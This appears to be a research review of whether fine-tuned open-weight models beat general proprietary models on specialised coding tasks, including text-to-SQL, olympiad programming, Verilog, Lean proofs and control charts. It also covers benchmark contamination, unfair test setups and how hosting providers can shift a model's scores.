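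| Skill | The tuned model writes better SQL, because general training did not reward this ability enough | The gain from tuning carries over to unfamiliar databases |
| Exposure | The model met the benchmark's own data during training | Even untuned open models do well on old public benchmarks, and worse on new ones or on reworded questions |
| Weak test | The tester ran the general model at low reasoning effort or with a prompt that did not suit it | The gap closes when the general model gets more effort and a better prompt |

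More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Skill is useful to a buyer on any database, but conventions are useful only to a buyer who shares them. A lead that comes from a weak test would disappear in actual use.

An overall score cannot show which explanation is right, because two models with the same score can fail on different questions. *SQLSpace* (Srikanth, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2025) describes text-to-SQL questions by 187 yes-or-no features, such as whether the query includes a subquery or whether the question uses exact column names. It then groups similar questions and compares 13 models on each group. On several groups, cheaper models beat more expensive ones. The groups are approximate, because GPT-4o judged the features and was right only 73% of the time in a sample checked by two of the researchers. Still, a narrow task can fall in a group where the usual ranking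 is reversed, even before anyone tunes a model.

### Conventions

Annotators' conventions settle details that a question leaves open. Suppose someone asks who has spent the most in the shop database, and two customers are tied. A query that sorts the totals and keeps the first row returns one name, while a query that keeps every total equal to the maximum returns two. Both are competent SQL, but only the one that matches the annotators' choice counts as correct under execution accuracy. General training does little to help a model guess that choice, but a model can learn it from thousands of examples by the same annotators.

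Even Zhu and Choi's tuned model, which learned from examples that experts had checked for such choices, departed from some conventions. Of the 64 wrong answers they examined, 20 came from questions that left the form of the output open, the largest single cause. One question asked for a ratio of male in-patients to outpatients, and the model gave the plain ratio where the gold query gave a percentage. Another asked about posts tagged "humor", and the model accepted posts with additional tags, while the gold query accepted only posts with that single tag.

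Conventions matter most where the SQL is easy. *LLMSQL* (Pihulski, Charchut and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up WikiSQL, a set of about 80,000 questions that each concern one Wikipedia table. The queries pick a column, may apply a function such as COUNT or SUM, and filter rows with =, > or <. They contain no joins or nested queries. DeepSeek-R1, a large general model, scored 88.4% without tuning, while tuned models with fewer than 10 billion parameters passed 90%. DeepSeek-R1 can write much harder SQL, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the difference.

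Some of DeepSeek-R1's answers may have been correct but marked wrong. One question asks how many people attended when the opponent was the Twins, but the gold query counts the matching games instead of adding up their attendance. Pihulski and colleagues left mistakes of this kind in the cleaned set because finding them requires someone to read each question. A tuned model can gain points by learning to repeat them. DeepSeek-R1 is open-weight, so the result concerns general models, whether open-weight or proprietary.

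### Skill, tested on unfamiliar databases

If a tuned model has learned only conventions, its gains should not carry over to databases that other people annotated. Li and colleagues, who built OmniSQL, tested this by tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the gold queries of Spider and BIRD, then evaluating it on two datasets it had not trained on. ScienceBenchmark has 299 questions about research policy, astrophysics and cancer research, and their version of EHRSQL has 1,008 questions about hospital records. The tuned model scored 43.8% on ScienceBenchmark and 31.4% on EHRSQL, while GPT-4 Turbo, without tuning, scored 59.2% and 43.1%.

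Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models tuned on public data generalise badly. But the small model was already far behind GPT-4 Turbo before any tuning, so the effect of tuning shows up only in a comparison of the same model before and after:

| Model | Further training | BIRD development set (%) | Science databases (%) | Hospital records (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 50.9 | 45.2 | 24.3 |
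| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Gold queries from Spider and BIRD | 55.1 | 43.8 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | OmniSQL's full mixture | 63.9 | 50.2 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | None | 64.5 | 54.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | OmniSQL's full mixture | 64.5 | 57.2 | 42.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 62.0 | 59.2 | 43.1 |

Tuning on Spider and BIRD alone raised the small model's score by 4.2 points on BIRD and 7.1 on the hospital records in EHRSQL. Its score on the science databases fell by 1.4 points, or only four questions. Annotation conventions are unlikely to explain the hospital gain, since BIRD's annotators had no part in EHRSQL. The gain was also fragile. Adding worked reasoning to the same training examples cut the hospital score to 26.0% while raising the other two.

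The result is clearer for the 32-billion-parameter model. Training it on OmniSQL's full mixture, which includes synthetic examples, did not improve its BIRD score but raised its hospital score by six points. Training that taught only BIRD's conventions would have raised the BIRD score and not the hospital score. With the full mixture, the model came within a point of GPT-4 Turbo on hospital records and within two on science. Broad training therefore transferred well, and much better than training on two benchmarks.

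The gain came with a small loss of general knowledge. On Spider-DK, a set of questions that depend on unstated common knowledge, the tuned 14- and 32-billion-parameter models scored 0.7 and 2.2 points below their untuned versions. Li and colleagues suggest that the untuned models had kept more of what they learned from ordinary text.

Cai and colleagues partly replicated this result in 2026. COAL-SQL, trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model, gained 14.0 points on BIRD, 11.9 on hospital records and 8.7 on science. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to the hospital and science databases, which the model had never seen, but it still trailed GPT-4 Turbo on both. The paper's figures for the OpenAI models match OmniSQL's almost exactly, so only the tuned model's results are new.

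The closest thing to a test against a more recent general model is ReViSQL-235B's result on the SQLite questions in Spider 2.0. It beat the best pipeline running on GPT-5.2 by 2.2 points, or three questions, compared with a lead of 4.4 points on Arcwise-Plat-SQL.

Cai and colleagues' experiments also suggest what transfers. They reduce each query to a skeleton by removing the names of tables and columns and the particular values. A query for the names of employees over 18, in alphabetical order, becomes

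```sql
SELECT _ FROM _ WHERE _ ORDER BY _
```

They then compared two ways of adding 3,500 examples to the training set. Choosing examples with skeletons missing from the existing set, instead of choosing at random, added 0.5 points on BIRD and 4.1 on the science databases. The 4.1-point gain is only about 12 questions, but a larger gain on unfamiliar databases is what we would expect if the model is learning SQL patterns that work on any database. In another experiment, they trained one model on 3,000 random BIRD questions and another on 3,000 that required no totals, counts or averages. The second model did worse overall, and it fell furthest behind on questions that needed those calculations.

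Some abilities transfer less easily than others. During COAL-SQL's training, mistakes in joins, aggregation and nesting fell sharply early on, while wrong choices of table, column or value declined slowly. Choosing the right column depends on knowing the particular database, which a model cannot learn elsewhere.

### Exposure to benchmark data

Spider and BIRD publish training questions about one group of databases and test on another, so a model trained on those questions learns the annotators' style without seeing the test answers. Developers of tuned models do this openly. A model that has seen the development questions, however, may have memorised the answers, which researchers call contamination.

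General models may have been trained on the same material without their developers disclosing it. Li and colleagues found that some untuned open-weight models beat OpenAI's models on the standard test sets but lost to them elsewhere. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Llama-3.1-70B led GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo by 2.5 to 3.2 points on BIRD but trailed them by 5.7 to 8.5 points on hospital records. Li and colleagues think the open-weight models' developers had probably included the Spider and BIRD training sets in the training data. This would also explain why further tuning on BIRD did not improve Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's BIRD score. The explanation remains an inference, because Li and colleagues did not inspect the training data, and the OpenAI models may just have been better at medical questions.

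A newer study, *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026), looked for contamination by rewording the questions. It used GPT-5 to write ten versions of each and ranked them by how far their grammar departed from the original. A model's scores should fall as the wording changes if it has memorised the original, and stay about the same across all ten if it can work from the question's meaning. The study tested four open-weight models and two proprietary ones, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini.

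On Spider (2018), every model lost more than ten points of accuracy on the versions of the questions worded least like the originals, while on BIRD (2023) accuracy hardly changed. In one Spider example, a model answered correctly when asked for "all distinct countries" of singers over 20, but left out DISTINCT when asked for the "unique countries".

Safarzadeh and colleagues had people check 100 Spider examples, and the checkers judged more than 85% of the rewordings to have the same meaning as the original. Faulty rewordings may therefore account for some of the loss on Spider, although they should have lowered scores on BIRD too. When Llama 4 Maverick wrote the new versions, the losses on Spider were smaller:

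| Model | Type | Original questions (%) | Most distant rewording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | open-weight | 77.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | open-weight | 76.4 | 68.4 |
| o3-mini | proprietary | 76.4 | 70.2 |

The open-weight models lost about eight points and o3-mini about six, a difference too small to show that contamination mainly helps open-weight models. Safarzadeh and colleagues describe the link between a benchmark's age and the losses as a correlation, because older benchmarks also differ in difficulty and style.

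The stability on BIRD matters most for the results in the previous section, because it suggests that remembered wording explains little of any model's BIRD score. But the study did not include tuned SQL models, and rewording a question does not affect what a model has learned about ties or output columns.

Cai and colleagues checked their training data for overlap with BIRD's development questions. None of their 12,644 training questions was identical to a development question or shared 13 consecutive words with one, and only 2.1% of the development questions shared eight consecutive words with a training question. These results cover only the data they added, not the data Alibaba had used to train the starting model.

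### Weak tests of the general model

Some published comparisons put the general model at a disadvantage. *BAPPA* (Ahmed, Ahasan and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 open-weight models on BIRD Mini-Dev with its own step-by-step prompt and reported the best of several runs, but took GPT-4's score of 47.8% from BIRD's GitHub page. Gemma 3 27B scored higher, at 52.4%, but other people had measured GPT-4's score with a different prompt.

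Zhu and Choi's comparison with GPT-5.2 was much more careful, but its setup could still have held the general model back. The tuned model had spent its whole training under the settings that the two models shared, and Zhu and Choi do not report rewriting the older pipelines' prompts to suit GPT-5.2.

The examples in the prompts may also have put GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage. OpenSearch, the best of the pipelines, takes them from BIRD's training set, where about half of the gold queries needed correction. GPT-5.2 may therefore have imitated errors that lose marks on the corrected test, while the tuned model had learned from corrected examples.

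Weak testing of GPT-5.2 cannot explain the whole result, because Kimi-K2.6 gained ten points from its training under the same prompt and settings. It is harder to say how much of the 8.4-point lead over OpenSearch would survive a fair test. Such a test would allow the general model full reasoning effort, show it corrected examples, and choose its prompt on separate practice questions. None of the comparisons described so far does all three.

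### Tuning a proprietary model

Most head-to-head results compare a tuned open-weight model with a proprietary model as its owner released it. An untuned score is a lower bound on the best score a model could reach with training, since anyone can discard a tuned version that turns out worse, but it is a poor guide to how high that best score could be. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B started 8.9 points ahead of Llama-3.1-8B on BIRD, but was only 3.1 points ahead after Cai and colleagues trained both in the same way. A particular training run can still leave a model below its untuned score, as happened when Kimi-K2.6 was trained on uncorrected BIRD questions.

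Tuning can improve proprietary models too. Distillery, a system that uses GPT-4o tuned on BIRD's training set, reached 67.2% on the development set. Untuned GPT-4o scored 61.9% with one answer per question and 64.0% when Li and colleagues took a majority vote over eight. Distillery also selects tables, retrieves examples and repairs queries, so tuning accounts for only part of the gain. OmniSQL-32B, an open-weight model also tuned on BIRD, scored 67.0% with voting, about the same as Distillery.

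The owner of a proprietary model decides whether and how customers can tune it. In 2025, OpenAI let customers tune GPT-4.1 on example answers, and o4-mini on scores from a grader that the customer defined. Anthropic offered tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, a small and already dated model, through Amazon's cloud. Amazon's Nova Forge goes further by letting customers add their own data while a Nova model is being trained. Owners change these options often and may not offer tuning for a new flagship, so buyers need to check the exact model they plan to use.

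A tuning service that accepts only example answers rules out reinforcement learning like ReViSQL's, in which the model explores a live database and a program scores the result. Whatever kind of tuning the service allows, the model's owner keeps the parameters, and the tuned copy lasts only as long as the owner supports it.

A prompt can supply some of what a model would learn from tuning. Conventions are the easiest to supply, because a company can write down that results should include all ties and that revenue excludes refunds. Facts about the database also help, as they did for GPT-5-mini on Shen and colleagues' clinical questions. Srikanth and colleagues improved accuracy by predicting which questions a model would get wrong and rewording them first.

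Solved examples help only if they resemble the task. Zhu and Choi found that OpenSearch did better on Spider 2.0 with no examples than with examples from BIRD and the original Spider. Instructions and examples also take up space in every request, and the customer pays for them each time, whereas fine-tuning stores what they teach in the model's parameters.

### When the tuned model is likely to win

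A tuned model has the best chance of beating a stronger general model when conventions are stable. If a company changes its definition of an active customer, it can edit a prompt the same day, but a model trained on the old definition may keep using it until someone retrains it. ReViSQL reduces this problem by rewarding the model for following the notes supplied with each question. A company that trains this way can put changeable definitions in the notes and use training for lasting conventions, such as how to handle duplicates.

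The task also needs training examples with correct answers, and a program must be able to check the model's answers because the reward depends on that check. Clean examples matter most when the starting model is strong, because wrong ones can make it unlearn more correct answers. Dave and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey, attributing progress in text-to-SQL less to model size than to clean data, knowledge of the database and feedback from running queries.

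Finally, the work must stay close to the training data. Dave and colleagues list transfer to unseen databases among the open problems, and a change in the task's form can be just as damaging. *TACO* (2026) tests systems on questions that do not name the tables to use, and some of the questions need data from several databases. All the systems scored between 6% and 15%. Models tuned for SQL scored 8% to 10%, about the same as a pipeline built on GPT-4o, because their training examples had always specified the database to query.

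A company can estimate this distance before paying for any training. Using Srikanth and colleagues' features, it can count how often its own questions need subqueries, outside knowledge or a guess at a column's meaning, and compare the counts with a benchmark's. More directly, it can write a few hundred questions about its databases, keep them out of training, and run both models on them with the same notes.

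## Results on other specialised programming tasks

Tuned open-weight models have so far beaten frontier models on some tests of hardware code, as they have on text-to-SQL, but not on contest programming or formal proofs. Text-to-SQL suits tuning partly because a program can check every answer, and the other three tasks share that advantage. A judge can run a contest program on test cases, a simulator can run a circuit design, and a proof checker can accept or reject a proof. These results suggest that automatic checking is not enough for a tuned open-weight model to beat a frontier model.

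### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school pupils. The 2025 contest had six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants could submit up to 50 programs per problem and earned partial credit for solving only some of its subtasks.

In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) tuned two of NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models for coding contests. They collected 22,000 problems, excluding those they would test on, and had the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash write worked solutions. The smaller model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, trained on 1.2 million of these solutions and then went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), receiving a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The larger model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC,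 trained on 478,000 solutions but had no reinforcement learning on contest problems, which would have cost too much at its size.

Both models then refine their programs during the test:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem.
2. Software discards the ones that do not compile and picks ten that differ from each other.
3. The judge scores those ten on each subtask.
4. The model receives the scores and the most useful programs, and writes the next batch.

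Five rounds use up the 50 submissions. These are the scores out of 600 on the 2025 problems, where a gold medal required 438.3:

| Stage | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, one answer | 130 | 273 |
| After supervised training, one answer | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning, one answer | 291 | not done |
| After one round of refinement | 361 | 344 |
| After five rounds | 468 | 502 |

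Supervised training added 150 points to the smaller model's score, reinforcement learning added 11 and refinement added 177. Even after tuning, neither model beat the best general open-weight models. With one answer per problem, GLM-5.2 earned 66.0% of the points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote the training solutions, earned 55.3%, compared with 50.7% for Ultra-CC and 48.5% for Nano-CC. Nano-CC's advantage is its size, since it uses only 3 billion parameters at a time.

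Ficek and colleagues did not test any proprietary models. OpenAI entered the 2025 olympiad with a group of general-purpose models, none trained for the event. Its system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants under the contest's time and submission limits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. The rank does not show whether OpenAI scored higher than Ultra-CC's 502.

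Smaller tuned models later did well on the same problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 439.28 points for a 30-billion-parameter model, about one point above the gold cutoff. An earlier 14-billion-parameter model, from *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), scored 90.37 on the problem Triples, compared with 75.29 for OpenAI's system, but its total of 343.37 was enough only for silver.

The ICPC World Finals, a university contest, allows a more direct comparison because a team's score is the number of problems it solves out of 12. OpenAI's general-purpose models solved all 12 in 2025, 11 of them on the first submission, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, according to *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2026). A year later, Ultra-CC solved an average of 9.6 of the same problems after refinement, and Nano-CC averaged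 9.4.

In 2026 NVIDIA's team ran Ultra-CC during the olympiad, before the problems were public. The run was unofficial but kept to the contest's time limit, submission limit and ban on internet access. The team had retrained the model on solutions from the stronger GLM-5.2 and used up to 760 processors. It also quantised the model (stored its parameters at lower precision). This reduced the single-answer score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but made the model 3.7 times as fast, so it could try many more programs within the time limit.

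Zhang and colleagues gave the same 2026 problems to general models in two harnesses, meaning the prompts, tools and limits through which a model works. The harnesses were Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and HOA, the team's own system. In HOA, one copy of the model writes a solution and another reviews it without seeing the first copy's reasoning. The solution goes back for repair until the reviewer accepts it.

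| System | Type | Score on IOI 2026 (out of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in HOA | proprietary, general | 600 |
| Kimi K3 in HOA | open-weight, general | 600 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | proprietary, general | 562 |
| Ultra-CC, live run | open-weight, tuned for contests | 535.4 |
| Ultra-CC, average of five later runs | open-weight, tuned for contests | 521.7 |
| Best human contestant | | 498.3 |
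| Kimi K3 in Codex | open-weight, general | 400 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.6 points higher than the tuned model did live, although its testers did no contest-specific tuning. The comparison favours GPT-5.6 because Zhang and colleagues do not mention a contest time limit for their runs. Kimi K3 gained 200 points from a change of harness, more than Nano-CC gained from all its training.

A weak harness can also make a strong proprietary model look poor. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort, with one attempt per problem. The model scored below the average contestant on two of three olympiad problems.

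### Hardware code in Verilog

Engineers use Verilog to describe digital circuits, including how data move between registers on each clock cycle. To test a design, software simulates the circuit, feeds it inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Good public examples are scarce because chip companies treat their designs as trade secrets, so models can still improve with tuning. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a review, found that supervised training improved single models more than better prompts did.

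Specialised models had mixed results against general models in 2025. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) used RLVR to train a 7-billion-parameter model that matched or beat DeepSeek-R1, a general open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. *VeriReason* (2025) reported that its model beat GPT-4 Turbo, which was already old. *VeriThoughts* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 examples. That model solved 43.7% of the VerilogEval benchmark, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 66.3%. On the researchers' own benchmark, the VeriThoughts model scored 78.5%, while Qwen3-14B, a general model of the same size, scored 87.4%.

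*ChipMATE* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares its tuned model with newer models. The system uses two specialised versions of Qwen3.5-9B. One writes the circuit in Verilog and the other writes a Python program that should behave identically. Software runs both programs on 1,000 random inputs. If the outputs differ, each version gets a description of the mismatch and tries to repair its own code without seeing the other's. The system keeps a repair only if the two programs then agree more often. This method needs no reference answer, but two programs with the same mistake would pass.

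Both versions went through supervised training and then reinforcement learning, first separately and then as a pair. Supervised training again gave the largest gain, 22 points on VerilogEval. The table shows the share of problems solved per attempt:

| Model | VerilogEval v2 (%) | RTLLM v2 (%) | ChipBench (%) | CVDP, design from a specification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 | 64.8 | 31.3 | 42.8 |
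| GPT-5.5 | 84.7 | 63.2 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| ChipMATE 9B, pair of models | 80.1 | 75.8 | 36.7 | 40.4 |
| ChipMATE 9B, Verilog model alone | 75.3 | 71.9 | 30.0 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untuned | 48.5 | 36.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

The tuned pair scored higher than the proprietary models on two benchmarks, RTLLM v2 and ChipBench, and lower on two others. Its 11-point lead on RTLLM v2 is a difference of five or six designs out of 50, and its lead on ChipBench is only a few problems. The pair could also revise its work, whereas the proprietary models answered once. Without revision, the tuned model led only on RTLLM v2.

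The proprietary models may also have been capable of more. Yu and colleagues limited every model to 16,384 tokens, which is little for a model that reasons at length. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 42.8% of the CVDP problems in their test, but the older Claude Sonnet 4 solved 49.5% of the same category in *ACE-RTL* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025) introduced CVDP, a set of 783 problems written by NVIDIA's hardware engineers. The best general model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34% of them. On VerilogEval, whose problems average 16 lines of code, the best systems now exceed 95%, according to *ChipCraftBrain* (2026).

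Deng and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, tuned the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 1.7 million synthetic examples, without reinforcement learning. These are its results on four kinds of CVDP problem, with one answer per attempt:

| Task | Problems | Tuned 32B model (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a partial design | 94 | 39.6 | 36.2 | 37.9 |
| Write a design from a specification | 78 | 49.7 | 42.3 | 49.5 |
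| Modify an existing design | 55 | 65.1 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| Fix a bug | 35 | 56.0 | 54.3 | 51.4 |

On modification, the tuned model solves about 12 more problems than the better proprietary model. On each of the other tasks, it leads by less than two. Deng and colleagues attribute the large lead to their training data. They had language models remove features from finished designs, and the tuned model learned to restore them. But they made the bug-fixing examples in a similar way, by inserting faults, and the tuned model has almost no advantage over GPT-5 on that task.

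Older tuned models did badly on CVDP. CodeV-7B, for instance, solved none of the modification or bug-fixing problems. These models had been trained mainly to write short designs from a specification.

The full ACE-RTL system solved between 81% and 96% of the problems in each category. This is weak evidence of how well the tuned model performs by itself, because the system also uses Claude Sonnet 4 to diagnose errors and may run its code against the benchmark's own tests up to 30 times.

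CVDP also has tasks in which a model must edit files and use tools (*Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, 2026). In *Trace2Skill* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each solved 12 of 24 such tasks. The comparison did not include a tuned open-weight model.

### Machine-checked proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. The kernel needs no reference answer to check a proof, and a wrong proof cannot pass by luck. The remaining risk is that the formal statement misrepresents the original problem.

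Several specialised open-weight provers came out in 2025, including DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. The evidence that they beat the general models of that year is indirect. Zhang and colleagues list these provers without testing them, but they do show how poorly even the general models of 2026 write Lean unaided. They used 50 problems from PutnamBench, a set of 672 university contest problems. These are their provisional counts of proofs found:

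| Model | Single reply | Codex | HOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (proprietary) | 3 | 46 | 50 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 | 4 | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 0 | 4 | 13 |

General models in 2026 proved at most three of 50 problems in a single reply, so a 2025 model trained for Lean probably had an easy lead over its general rivals. That lead depended on the general models working without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol went from three proofs to 46 in Codex, where it can run Lean, read the error messages and repair its proof. The open-weight general models barely improved with tools until they also had HOA's reviewer.

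Specialised open systems remain strong on contest mathematics. Of the 672 PutnamBench problems, Mistral's open prover solved 658, Goedel-Architect solved 642, and GPT-5.6 Sol in HOA solved all of them, so the benchmark no longer separates the best systems. Lean-Eval, with 304 research-level problems, is harder. GPT-5.6 scored 112 by OpenAI's own count and 251 in HOA. The specialised provers that Zhang and colleagues list, all closed, scored between 156 and 246.

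General proprietary models with good tools have caught up with specialised provers, although GPT-5.6 on its own trailed them on research problems. OpenAI has resolved the Navier–Stokes problem with a proof formalised in Lean. It has not released both the model and the full system around it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that success came from specialisation.

### Industrial control charts

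Many factory machines run on programmable controllers, which engineers often program with sequential function charts. These look like flowcharts and contain steps, transitions and short pieces of code. For *LLM4SFC*, Glick, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025) collected 2,390 charts from 34 manufacturing projects at Bosch's research arm. They tuned seven open-weight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on about 1,900 (80%) of the charts and compared the tuned models with untuned proprietary ones.

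OpenAI's o3-mini produced valid charts 99.25% of the time, and the best of the tuned models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, did so 81.88% of the time. They scored 99.16% and 77.99% on a further check that a chart cannot reach an unsafe state. The proprietary models made ten attempts per chart and the open-weight models made five. This difference matters only if a chart counts as solved after one valid attempt. The score probably counts every attempt, because 99.25% does not correspond to a whole number of the 239 test charts.

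A valid chart follows the rules of the format but could still control the machine wrongly. On a separate measure of how well a chart matched the request, the two groups scored almost the same, at about 0.9 out of 1.

The tuning was also light, since Glick and colleagues used LoRA and did not reward the models for charts that passed the checks. Their tuned 32-billion-parameter model scored 70.1%, lower than the 14-billion-parameter one from the same family, which suggests that better training was possible. The proprietary models are from 2024 and 2025, so the result does not compare a heavily tuned model with current frontier models.

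### Quantum programming

Qiskit is a software library for programming quantum computers. Its interface changed so much between versions 0.43, 1.3 and 2.0 that code written for one often fails on another. Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, asked models to solve 50 tasks for a named version and ran the code on that version.

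Six proprietary models had an average success rate of 0.539, and ten open-weight models averaged 0.314. Claude Opus 4.7 was best, at 0.669. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2, scored 0.496, just behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.507. The gap between the averages is wider because the comparison includes three open-weight models whose training data ended before version 1.3 came out. Without them, the open-weight average would be 0.373.

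No model scored above 0.52 on version 1.3. Rasyidi and Faiz also gave models short notes on the changes between versions and asked them to repair code that had broken on a newer version. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired every program that had to run on version 2.0, but only 12% of those for version 1.3, where old and new ways of writing the same thing overlap.

None of the open-weight models had extra training on Qiskit, so the test compared general models with each other. It limited replies to 1,024 tokens, and its checks mostly confirmed that the code ran, not that the quantum circuit was correct.

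### What separates the wins from the losses

The tuned models did best on tasks that general training had covered poorly. Verilog is scarce in public text, whereas contest problems are plentiful and the large developers compete on them openly. A model specialised for contests therefore has to beat general models whose developers already work hard on the same problems. In 2024 OpenAI still built a specialised model for the informatics olympiad, but a year later its general models won gold there.

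Tuned models lost on sequential function charts, which are even rarer than Verilog, so scarcity alone is not enough for tuned models to win. Glick and colleagues had about 1,900 charts, compared with 87,000 examples for ChipMATE's Verilog model and 1.7 million for Deng and colleagues'. ReViSQL succeeded with about 2,500 SQL questions, but it had expert-corrected answers, a reward from running each query, and a much stronger starting model. The contest results also suggest that the starting model matters, since Ultra-CC beat Nano-CC on all three of NVIDIA's single-answer tests after far less training.

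Task length also matters. The Verilog wins came on problems a model can answer in one reply or a few short rounds. On PutnamBench, the proprietary model's lead over Kimi K3 grew from two proofs to 42 once both could use tools over a long session. Kimi K3 had no special training for Lean. A tuned open-weight model might have kept up, but only if its training had included long sessions with tools.

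Differences in test conditions may also explain part of ChipMATE's lead on two of its four benchmarks and part of GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on the olympiad. ChipMATE's pair could revise its code, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had one attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol worked without the contest time limit that applied to Ultra-CC. None of these tests gives a heavily tuned open-weight model and a leading proprietary model of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, the same tools and number of attempts.

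## Why a score from one provider may not hold at another

A benchmark score describes a model running on one server, with particular settings and a particular program reading its answers. The same weights can score differently elsewhere, and an open-weight model may have many hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) found that 23 of the 29 providers it tracked offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. Proprietary models have fewer hosts, but their owners can change the service without telling customers.

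### From the parameters to a scored answer

Developers usually publish a model's parameters as 16-bit numbers, or for some recent models as a mix of 16-bit and 4-bit numbers, and a hosting provider may quantise them further to save memory. Quantisation rounds every parameter, because an 8-bit number can take at most 256 values and a 4-bit number 16. The rounding slightly shifts the probabilities of the tokens. This matters most where two tokens are nearly tied, such as `customer` and `order_id` after GROUP BY when the model answers the shop question, which customers have spent more than 100 in total.

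*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) repeated a test of how far models rely on remembered history, using one model at several precisions. Compared with the 8-bit reference run, the main estimate shifted at 16 bits but stayed stable at 4 bits, so lower precision does not always produce a bigger change.

The server then uses the chat template, a short program published with the model, to combine the messages into one string of text, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. A provider may also put its own instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's message. A difference in the template or system prompt changes the model's input, even when the customer sends the same words.

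For each position in the reply, the model gives every possible token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the server converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature. If `customer` scores 2, `order_id` scores 1 and no other token is likely, the server picks `customer` 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At 0 it always takes the highest-scoring token. A related setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens before the draw. Reasoning models also have an effort setting that controls how long they reason. When a request omits these settings, the server uses the provider's defaults, which differ between providers.

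Providers also limit the length of the input and the reply. A schema that is too long may lose some of its tables, and a model that reaches the output limit while still reasoning never writes its query.

A busy server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can change the total slightly. A model can therefore give different answers to the same question even at a temperature of 0. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines in which Qwen3-235B gave 80 distinct replies in 1,000 attempts at that temperature.

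If the model can run exploratory queries, as in ReViSQL, it writes a tool call in a fixed format for each one. A parser on the server has to recognise the call and pass it on. If the parser fails, the query doesn't run, and the model answers without its results.

Finally, the tester's program has to find the SQL in the reply. This can go wrong because SELECT and WITH, which open most queries, can also open English sentences. Beskorovainyi's first program sometimes started reading in the middle of an explanation. Its replacement takes the last code block in the reply or, if there is none, the first line that starts with SELECT or WITH. By a rough count, the first program affected at most five answers per run.

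### One SQL model on two servers

Beskorovainyi tested two copies of the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on BIRD's 1,534 development questions, using the same prompt and a temperature of 0 for both. One copy ran on a rented processor under vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. The other was a hosted copy reached through OpenRouter. In October 2026, OpenRouter's only provider for this model was Cloudflare, which does not disclose the precision it uses.

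The self-hosted copy scored 54.89% and the Cloudflare copy 51.56%. A gap of 3.3 points could easily pass for the cost of quantisation, but most of it came from missing spaces. The hosted copy's replies arrived without the spaces next to digits:

| What the query should contain | What arrived |
|---|---|
| `> 500 AND` | `>500AND` |
| `LIMIT 1` | `LIMIT1` |

In each test configuration, 81 to 88 queries had a digit touching the next keyword, and SQLite could not run any of them. On 53 questions, only the self-hosted copy was correct, and on 45 of these the two copies' queries differed only in their spacing.

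Beskorovainyi wrote a repair program that puts a space between a digit and the SQL keyword after it, except in quoted text, and ran the hosted model again. The hosted model then scored 54.50%. Where the two copies still disagreed, the self-hosted copy was right eight times and the hosted copy twice, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.11). Whatever precision Cloudflare used, it made little difference to this model's SQL.

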